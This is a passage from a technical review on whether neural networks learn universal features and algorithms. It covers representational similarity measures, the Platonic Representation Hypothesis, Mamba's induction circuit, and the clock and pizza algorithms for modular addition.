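Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report what sounds like the opposite result in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. In an appendix comparing Mamba, a state-space model, with a transformer, they write that only 5% of features are "transferable" between the architectures. They also report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and infer that features which look alike often encode different information. Olah and colleagues had warned of the same possibility with their example of fur and dogs.

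The passage doesn't define a transferable feature or describe a test for one, so the 5% can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' correlations. The word "feature" also means different things in the two studies. Wang and colleagues expanded 768 activation values into 24,576 features, while Mohan and colleagues compressed 768 values into 230 before analysing them further. This compression could merge features that a larger dictionary would separate. Their transformer was a GPT-2 trained on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, whereas Mamba was trained on a much larger and more varied collection, so the two models differed in more than architecture.

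The same appendix reports a "universality score" of 78% for Mamba's circuits, which measures how consistently they respond to different kinds of text within Mamba, not whether other networks have them. The 5% is weak evidence for radical variety until there is a definition of transfer and a figure for how well features transfer between two networks of the same architecture.

### Induction without attention

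Wang and colleagues also looked for the induction circuit in Mamba. They ran the model on a sequence of the form "A B … A" and on an altered version with "B" replaced by a different token. They then copied activations from the altered run into the original run, one path at a time. If this lowered the model's score for "B", that path must have carried information the model needed.

The most important path went through the running state in layer 17 of 24. Just before that state, a local convolution blends each position with the few before it. At the token after "B", the convolution combines information about "A" and "B" and writes it into the state. At the second "A", the model retrieves "B" from the state. Mamba could in principle have stored the pair one position earlier, at "B". Wang and colleagues call this delay the "off-by-one" motif. They saw it again in an early look at how Mamba completes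 sentences with the right name, but they don't know what causes it.

The transformer and Mamba use the same algorithm, but their circuits differ. Both store each token together with the one before it, then use the earlier token to retrieve the later one. A transformer keeps every earlier position available and attends back to the right one, while Mamba has to put the information into its state as it processes each token. This comes close to meeting Polger and Shapiro's standard for multiple realization, because the function is the same and the differences lie in how each model performs it. However, the evidence is qualitative, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how similar the circuits are.

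Even if Mamba and Pythia are a real case of multiple realization, they support only the modest thesis, because they are different kinds of system. Fittschen and colleagues' three transformers were all of one kind, and the clearest difference in induction among them was where the heads formed.

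## Whether whole representations converge

Counts of matching neurons or features can make two networks look less alike than they are, because the networks may encode the same information along different directions. Researchers can avoid matching directions by comparing relations between inputs. For example, they can run the same pictures through both networks and check whether pictures that produce similar activations in one also produce similar activations in the other. This method works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons.

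### Measuring similarity without matching neurons

A standard measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each network, a researcher records one layer's activations for *m* inputs and subtracts the average activation from each. Multiplying the results for every pair of inputs, *hᵢ · hⱼ*, gives an *m* × *m* table *K* of how similarly the network represents them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a comparison of four rival studies of convergence, give a formula equivalent to this one:

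*CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)*

Here ⟨*K_A*, *K_B*⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding up the results, and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating all the activations doesn't change CKA, because it doesn't change any product *hᵢ · hⱼ*. Uniform scaling doesn't change CKA either, since doubling every activation multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. But uneven stretching can change it. Suppose one network places four pictures at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and another stretches the first axis threefold, placing them at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their CKA is 40 / (√8 × √328), or about 0.78.

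Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest to each other. For each input, the researcher lists its *k* nearest neighbours in each network and calculates the fraction that appears on both lists. If a picture's five nearest neighbours in one model include three of its five in another, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The score for the two models is the average over all the pictures. Two networks with a CKA of exactly 1 must have the same nearest neighbours for every input, but networks with the same neighbours can have a CKA well below 1 because their distances may differ.

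### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about whole representations is broader than the universality hypothesis. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and captions are like shadows of the same world, and larger and more capable networks recover more of that world.

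Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks tended to have similar neighbours, while weaker models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, most of which had no training in common. They gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

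The overlap was still low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) followed the original procedure, with 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours each, and obtained an overlap of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. On average, a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten neighbours.

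Huh and colleagues acknowledged that different senses may capture different information, which could prevent full convergence. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. They called this an important limitation of the hypothesis.

### Correcting for chance and model size

Large models can also score higher for reasons that have nothing to do with what they learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two. One is width, because CKA tends to be higher when activations have more dimensions, even if the two sets are unrelated. The formula in Shi and colleagues' paper shows how large the effect can be. If a researcher pairs the inputs at random, the expected score is

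*√(d_A × d_B) / (m − 1)*

where *d* is roughly the number of directions over which a layer's activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers that each spread over 100 directions would score about 0.10, and two that spread over 400 would score about 0.39. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is *k* / (*m* − 1), however wide the networks are.

The other reason is that deeper models offer more chances of a lucky match. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each allow 1,600.

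Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and set a threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If the raw score *s* is above *τ*, the corrected score is (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*). Otherwise it is 0. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

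Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

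Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer with the best real match. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested.

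However, the trends also depended on how the activations were prepared. For the BLOOMZ family, a simpler normalization changed the correlation from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Two of the four families had only three model sizes. On this evidence, it is unclear whether larger vision and language models have more similar geometry overall.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a different objection, that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale. To compare relations across the whole set of inputs without requiring equal distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input. It reports that these trees converge too. But in Shi and colleagues' tests, about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest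 neighbour, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbour overlap.

Even if it were well established that larger networks differ less from one another, this would have limited bearing on the radical thesis, which concerns how much networks of one kind differ.

### Coarse and fine agreement

The number of pictures also affects how much the two models' neighbours overlap. In a small collection, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection has only ten other cars, a car's picture and its caption may both have those ten as neighbours. In a collection with thousands of cars, the vision model's nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose, while the language model's may be captions about the same make of car.

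Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding up to 15 million other captioned pictures. The overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and in OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above the chance level of less than 0.000001, but the models share almost none of their closest neighbours. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead, the overlap stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore have similar broad groupings but differ in fine detail.

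Longer captions improved agreement with the vision models, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words, so the remaining gap isn't just due to captions leaving things out. The size of the gap also depended on the measure. CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the level for pairs of vision models, but a measure that ranks all the distances reached only 51% to 58%. CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which activations vary most, and these are the ones the models share.

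Models that process the same kind of input agree much better. In the larger collections, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues also compared Pythia models that differed only in their seeds, though they tested just four pairs. Each doubling of the collection cut the typical overlap between vision and language models by about a third, but cut the overlap between Pythia seeds by less than 1%. Agreement between the seeds therefore did not collapse at finer scales, and this comparison is the most relevant to the radical thesis because it holds the architecture, data and task fixed. Vision and language models are different kinds of system trained on different tasks, so their disagreement is little evidence for the radical thesis.

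In 2025 Jha and colleagues translated embeddings, the vectors that models use to represent whole inputs, from one model's space to another's without any examples of the same input in both models. They relied on cycle consistency, the requirement that translating an embedding into the other model's space and back returns the original. Without paired examples, the translator can use only the overall shape of each set of embeddings, so a successful translation suggests that the shapes are similar. Koepke and colleagues object that the evidence from translation and matching comes from restricted settings. For instance, one study that matched pictures with language without paired examples used image collections with only 100 categories.

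### What 162 vision models share

A single similarity score doesn't show what two networks have in common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts and measured how often each part recurred across the models. They recorded activations from each model's second-to-last layer for 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

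For each model, they made a table *S* of how similar every two photographs were, then looked for a smaller table *W* with no negative numbers such that

*S ≈ WWᵀ*

*W* has 50 columns, which the researchers call dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might give high weights to photographs of food, for example, and another to photographs of round metal objects. Because the photographs were the same for every model, the researchers could compare dimensions across models without matching their neurons.

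To score a dimension's universality, they:

1. paired the 50 dimensions of one model with the 50 of another, using each exactly once and choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity;
2. squared the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical patterns of weights and 0 for patterns with no overlap;
3. corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs, much as Gröger and colleagues had shuffled captions;
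4. averaged the results over the other 161 models.

For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.6 has a squared cosine of 0.36. If the chance threshold is 0.10, the corrected score is (0.36 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.29.

| Dimensions from | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
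| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Random noise scores slightly above zero, because about 5% of chance matches exceed the threshold and the rest count as zero instead of as negative numbers. The average score for trained models is more than six times the score for noise. The ranking of the models stayed similar when the researchers switched to photographs of cluttered scenes (a correlation of 0.81) or used only a random fifth of the models (0.97).

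The average is still only 0.196 for several reasons. Squaring and the chance correction both lower the scores. Even repeated analyses of the same model agree only up to about 0.84, so the highest score for any dimension, 0.54, is nearly two-thirds of what is realistically possible. Like the tests that matched single neurons, this one also misses content that two models divide up differently, such as when one model has a single dimension for food and the other has separate dimensions for fruit and cooked meals.

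The average also combines dimensions that recur widely across models with others that hardly recur at all. Human raters found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped photographs by the kind of object. Yet the less universal dimensions contributed about as much to each model's overall pattern of similarities, so a large part of each representation is particular to that model.

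One set of 25 networks shared the same architecture and training images, but each was trained on a single, different task, such as removing noise or estimating depth. Average scores for each type of task were only 0.05 to 0.12, and networks trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest. In the wider comparisons, neither architecture nor model size nor accuracy explained the differences in universality.

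Untrained networks, with random weights, agreed with one another slightly more than trained networks did, at 0.223. Random networks can therefore share structure that comes only from their architecture and the images. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that randomly initialized language models were also more alike than trained ones. Agreement among trained networks is thus not enough to show that they learned the same thing. The better evidence is that untrained networks scored only 0.047 against trained ones, so the structure that trained networks share is mostly different from the structure they would have had without training.

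Mahner and colleagues also used each model's dimensions to predict recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area that responds to objects, in two macaques. Models with higher average universality predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74. Among untrained networks, the correlation was only 0.06. More universal models were also better at predicting which of three pictures people would choose as the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76.

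These results suggest that similar distinctions between objects are important in both networks and primates. They don't show that cortex and networks work in the same way. The predictions came from weighted combinations of a model's dimensions, fitted to the recordings, and such a combination can match a response without reproducing the steps that led to it.

### Similar geometry and different computation

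Two networks can compute the same thing with different geometry. In the earlier example, where one network stretched an axis threefold, the next layer could divide its weights for that axis by three. Every later result would then be the same, but CKA would still be 0.78. The next layer's weights can cancel any reversible linear change in this way, not just a rotation.

Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress data and rebuild it. With unlimited data, the two networks in a pair compute the same output, but under ordinary training none of 500 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA score. Adding weight decay, which penalizes large weights, made their representations agree reliably. A low score can therefore reflect differences in the compressing weights that the rebuilding weights cancel out, and such differences do little to support the radical thesis.

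Researchers also can't ignore every linear change. If a network has 1,000 neurons and the test has 100 inputs, some linear map will almost always match its activations on those inputs to any other network's. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis without first specifying which changes leave a representation the same. If too many changes are allowed, convergence is nearly automatic, but if distances must match exactly, different models will generally fail to converge.

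Networks can also have the same geometry but compute differently. One of the two car classifiers described earlier relies on wheels and windows and the other on headlights and number plates, yet at some layer both could group cars together, far from animals, and have a CKA of nearly 1. CKA compares only how the networks arrange inputs at that layer, not how earlier layers produced the arrangement or how later layers use it.

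Model stitching, which Huh and colleagues cite as evidence of convergence, goes a little further. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and the combined network often performs well. This shows that the later layers can use the output of the other network's early layers, but the two sets of early layers may still compute their outputs differently.

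Similar geometry is therefore better evidence about what networks represent (their content) than about mechanism, though it isn't conclusive even about content. If two models group the same photographs of birds together, both might represent birds, or one might represent the sky behind them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to settle what a model represents, and suggests looking at how the model uses that structure in a task.

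*Convergence Without Understanding* examines both the structure of representations and their use in language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The similarity between models was concentrated in the layers before they reached a decision, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the models share a representation of their inputs but not the computations that turn it into answers. If their answers also differ, the models don't perform the same function, so this would not be a case of multiple realization. But the result means that a high similarity score can't rule out different mechanisms in models whose answers agree.

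## What networks learn when trained on modular addition

Modular addition is a convenient test of whether one function has many realizers. Small networks learn it perfectly, the correct answers are undisputed, and researchers can train hundreds of networks that differ only in their random seeds. The best-known counterexample to the universality hypothesis is a 2023 report that networks trained on the same modular sums use different algorithms. Two papers from 2025 argue that those algorithms are versions of a single algorithm.

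### Numbers on a circle

The network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *n* − 1, and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by *n*:

*c = (a + b) mod n*

With *n* = 12, modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. There are only *n*² possible questions, so researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

To the network, each number is at first an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes after 2. During training it usually learns an embedding, a list of values for each symbol. In many trained networks, pairs of directions in this list place the numbers on a circle:

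*Eₐ = (cos 2πfa/n, sin 2πfa/n)*

The frequency *f* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. When *n* = 12, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart if *f* = 1 and 150 degrees apart if *f* = 5. Frequencies *f* and *n* − *f* give the same circle in opposite directions, so there are about *n*/2 distinct frequencies. Most networks with learned embeddings use several of them at once. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of the task.

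### Adding angles or adding vectors

A network could use the circle in at least two ways. It could add the angles of the two points and find the number at the resulting angle, which is the "clock" algorithm. Or it could add the two points as vectors, which is the first step of the "pizza" algorithm. Here are both for two pairs that sum to 7, with *n* = 12 and *f* = 1:

| Pair | Sum of the angles | Sum of the vectors | Length | Direction |
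|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 60° + 150° = 210° | (−0.37, 1.37) | 1.41 | 105° |
| (0, 7) | 0° + 210° = 210° | (0.13, −0.50) | 0.52 | 285° |

The clock sends both pairs to 210 degrees, which is the position of 7. Vector addition sends them to different points, on opposite sides of one line through the centre. A trigonometric identity explains why:

*Eₐ + E_b = 2 cos(πf(a − b)/n) · (cos πf(a + b)/n, sin πf(a + b)/n)*

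The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on *a* + *b* and determines the line. The factor in front depends only on *a* − *b* and determines how far the point lies from the centre and on which side. For (2, 5) the factor is 1.41, and for (0, 7) it is −0.52. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza".

The network still has to treat the two ends of a line alike. Absolute values do this, and a network can build them from two ReLU neurons, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). If the vector sum is (*x*, *y*), one simple version computes

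- *α* = (|*x*| − |*y*|) / 2
- *β* = (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|) / (2√2)

For (2, 5) this gives (−0.50, −0.26), and for (0, 7) it gives (−0.18, −0.09). Both points now lie in the same direction, at about 207 degrees, which is closer to the direction for 7 than to that for any other number. They now differ only in their distance from the centre, with the second point nearer.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different answers, 8 and 10, but both vector sums are zero. If *n* is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite, and their vector sums are too short to be reliable. The clock avoids this problem but has to multiply, because cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*. Attention can multiply one input by a quantity that depends on another, whereas a ReLU layer can only approximate a product.

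The two algorithms also give different scores to each candidate answer *c*:

- **Clock:** cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*)
- **Pizza:** |cos(π*f*(*a* − *b*)/*n*)| · cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*)

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza's are lower for pairs that are nearly opposite.

### The discovery of the clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described the first algorithm to be found, the clock, in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

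The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines of the clock's form, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores. Using several frequencies helps separate the right answer from its neighbours. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. If the five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

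Nanda and colleagues also tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's scores. The network performed much worse when they removed any of the five frequencies, and slightly better when they removed all the others. They concluded that the attention and neuron layers multiply sines and cosines to add angles. They got broadly similar results with other depths, amounts of data and prime moduli.

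### A second algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named both algorithms and argued that some networks use the second. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they held constant, so that it added the two embeddings. Both networks reached perfect accuracy, but they gave different results on two tests.

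The first test, gradient symmetry, compares how a score would respond to a tiny change in the embedding of *a* and to the same change in the embedding of *b*. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two responses must be identical. If it multiplies them, each response depends on the other number, just as a small change in *x* alters *xy* by an amount proportional to *y*. Gradient symmetry was 99.4% in the network with constant attention and 33.4% in the standard one, where 100% means identical responses.

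The second test, distance irrelevance, measures whether the score of the right answer depends on *a* − *b*:

*q = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)*

If *a* − *b* fully determines the score, *q* is 0. The network with constant attention had a *q* of 0.17, as expected from the pizza formula, and the standard network had 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues then kept one circle at a time in the embeddings of the network with constant attention. For each of three circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Each circle works poorly for numbers that are nearly opposite on it, but those numbers are usually not opposite on another circle, so the circles compensate for one another.

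They described such a network as running several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. A circle that gets only a third of the sums right doesn't realize modular addition by itself, so the circles are better understood as parts of one realizer than as an example of Horgan's case of several realizers at once.

### Architecture, settings and seed

To find out when networks switch between the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues introduced an "attention rate" *α* between 0 and 1:

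*M′ = αM + (1 − α)J*

*M* is the network's learned attention and *J* is constant attention, so *α* = 1 gives a standard transformer and *α* = 0 gives the network that only adds. As *α* rose, both tests showed the trained networks changing fairly abruptly from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at a higher *α*. Zhong and colleagues suggested that wider networks have more powerful ReLU layers, which favour absolute values, while stronger attention makes multiplication easier. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

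Most of this variety therefore came from changes in architecture and settings. The seed mainly affected which frequencies a network used and how many. Near the boundary between the clock and pizza algorithms, it may also have determined which one a network learned, since Zhong and colleagues reported that small changes in the starting weights could lead to different algorithms. But the clearest contrast they reported was between networks with different kinds of attention. This is evidence against universality across architectures, but it gives much less support to the radical thesis.

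Zhong and colleagues' results posed a potentially larger problem for universality. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves instead. The researchers left these networks for later study, so there might have been many more algorithms to find.

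### One abstract algorithm

In May 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, traced the strange curves to how researchers had plotted the embeddings. The standard method plots the two directions along which the embeddings vary most. The numbers form a circle if both directions belong to the same frequency, but a looping curve if they belong to different ones, even though the network contains an ordinary circle for each frequency.

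McCracken and colleagues then proposed that all these networks use one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, if you divide a whole number by several others, no two of which share a factor, the remainders are enough to identify it among the whole numbers below the product of the divisors. For example, suppose the answer to a sum modulo 12 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second narrows it to 3, 7 or 11, so the answer is 7.

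Each of these lists is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed amount. A neuron whose response is a cosine can detect a coset. With *n* = 12, a cosine of frequency 4 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same value for 1, 4, 7 and 10. A cosine of frequency 3 repeats every four numbers, so it has the same value for 3, 7 and 11. A network with both frequencies can combine the information from both.

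This can't work exactly when *n* is prime, because then no frequency divides the numbers into such groups. McCracken and colleagues therefore defined approximate cosets, whose members produce similar rather than identical responses. For example, when *n* = 59, a neuron of frequency 17 might respond most strongly to 0. Since 17 × 7 = 119, one more than 2 × 59, moving seven numbers along brings the cosine almost back to where it was. The neuron's next strongest responses are therefore to 7 and 52, then to 14 and 45. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer ranks highly for all of them.

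If this account is right, a network shouldn't need many frequencies. McCracken and colleagues estimated how many it would need if training chose them at random. The right answer beats every other by more than *δm* with probability at least *ρ*, if the number of frequencies *m* satisfies

*m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)*

With *ρ* = ½ and *δ* ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to *m* > ln *n*. For *n* = 113, ln *n* is about 4.7, which is consistent with the five frequencies Nanda and colleagues had found. The derivation uses rough approximations, but in experiments the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*, both in plain networks (up to *n* = 4,999) and in transformers with either kind of attention (up to 4,013).

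Plain networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception, because they use all of the roughly *n*/2 frequencies. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Either change has a large effect on the circuits, though the individual neurons still respond as cosines.

Their other main evidence came from replacing neurons' actual responses with fitted waves. They did this in plain networks and transformers with one to four layers, training ten networks at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. Over a wide range of these settings, all ten networks kept perfect accuracy after the replacement. They also trained a separate set of 5,000 networks to add modulo 66, which has several factors, and networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

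A network could solve modular addition without fitting the abstract algorithm, for instance by memorizing all the answers or by carrying digits as an ordinary computer does. But the definition of an approximate coset is so broad that any neuron with a cosine response has one, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. The main empirical finding is therefore that neurons respond as waves of a few frequencies, and the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is an interpretation of why that works.

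### The disc and the torus

McCracken and colleagues still allowed that clocks and pizzas might be quite different ways to carry out the abstract algorithm. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the two are nearly the same at a lower level too. They started from a formula for what they call a simple neuron. Before ReLU, its value is

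*N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R)*

The phases *φ_L* and *φ_R* determine which values of *a* and *b* excite the neuron most. If the two phases are equal, the formula can be rewritten as

*N = (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ*

where *θₐ* = 2π*fa*/*n* and *φ* is the shared phase. The two expressions in brackets are the two coordinates of *Eₐ* + *E_b*. So however many neurons share a frequency, together they encode only the vector sum, which is a point in the pizza's disc.

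If the phases are independent, the same expansion gives four quantities, cos *θₐ*, sin *θₐ*, cos *θ_b* and sin *θ_b*. The neurons then encode the positions of *a* and *b* on two separate circles, which together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The network reduces the torus to the disc when it adds the two circles' coordinates together.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how the phases vary, simple neurons almost always encode either the disc or the torus. Before ReLU, they can't encode the clock's sum of angles, because that would require products such as cos *θₐ* cos *θ_b*, which simple neurons lack.

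To see which shape occurs, they analysed the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance among first-layer neurons with the same frequency, as a disc requires, so the network published as a clock had the pizza's shape. In a plain network that receives the two embeddings concatenated instead of added, four directions each accounted for about 25%, as a torus requires.

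The simple-neuron formula is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' measurements, because they looked at neurons after ReLU and the formula describes them before it. ReLU can turn a neuron that contains only separate waves in *a* and *b* into one that also contains a wave in *a* + *b*, just as the absolute values did in the pizza example. The two accounts differ on where the network does most of its multiplying. Nanda and colleagues attributed it to attention and the neurons together, while in the newer account, ReLU does nearly all of it.

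Later theory supports the view that simple neurons are enough. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of such neurons with independent phases answers correctly with probability approaching 1 as it gets wider. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for neurons that respond as square waves, which jump between two values instead of varying smoothly. So even the shape of the wave can vary without affecting accuracy in very wide networks.

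### How alike clocks and pizzas are

Two networks can't show what is typical, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more, each with one hidden layer, to add modulo 59. Their main text describes 703 networks across four architectures, but the appendix describes 703 of each, which would make 2,812. The architectures were transformers with constant attention (which supposedly learn the pizza algorithm), transformers with learned attention (which supposedly learn the clock algorithm), plain networks that add the two embeddings, and plain networks that concatenate them.

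For each neuron, they recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that excited it most. A simple neuron with equal phases responds most when *a* = *b*, so these pairs lie on a diagonal for a disc and are spread out for a torus. They compared the architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of measurements that is close to 0 when both follow the same distribution. They also applied it to the two tests that Zhong and colleagues devised.

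| Architectures compared | Pairs that excite neurons most | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Learned attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

By the first measure, the supposed clocks and pizzas are almost indistinguishable, and the main text gives an even smaller distance (0.024). In both, most neurons responded most strongly near the diagonal. This matters more for the radical thesis than the similarity between the two populations, because two populations can have similar distributions even if the networks within each differ widely, but here the neurons of hundreds of networks cluster in one place. The researchers also looked for holes in the neurons' geometry, using 100 seeds for each architecture at depths of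 one, two and three hidden layers. The first layers of both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs, and later layers moved towards the circle of answers.

The gradient test still separates the two kinds of transformer fairly well. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that it doesn't separate every network, but a distance of 0.775 hardly supports their remark that the two kinds are very close under all metrics. In the appendix, they also conclude from these tests that the transformers are far from pure vector addition, which fits poorly with their claim in the main text that the transformers share its disc.

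A small group of neurons found only in the networks with learned attention may partly explain this. Along with the simple pattern, these neurons contain a wave in *a* + *b* before ReLU, as a clock would produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention doing a little of the multiplying. A network with learned attention therefore seems to combine mostly pizza with some clock, which Zhong and colleagues had thought possible near the boundary.

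*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the original distinction between clocks and pizzas. It reports that on idealized scores for *n* = 31, the clock and pizza formulas each account for 81% of the variance in the other, so a good fit to one is weak evidence against the other. The paper therefore relies on distance irrelevance, which is between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and learning rule tested. All these networks are clocks by the standard of Zhong and colleagues. But networks with concatenated inputs also score high on this test, and their first layers contain a torus, not a sum of angles. The test measures how the final scores behave, so it can't by itself establish how the network computed them.

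### Multiplication and permutations

A similar dispute arose over modular multiplication. Earlier studies had found networks that used nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and messier algorithm than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks seemed to use so many frequencies because those studies looked for waves along the wrong ordering of the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³ (mod 7), their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they again found a few clean frequencies, because the network had turned multiplication into addition.

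Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, where every combination can be undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining means doing one reordering after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It assigns a matrix *ρ*(*a*) to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation, a different use of the word from the one in machine learning. The algorithm has three steps:

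1. Look up the matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*).
2. Multiply them to get *ρ*(*ab*).
3. Score each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹), which is highest when *c* = *ab*.

For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*), so the clock is a special case.

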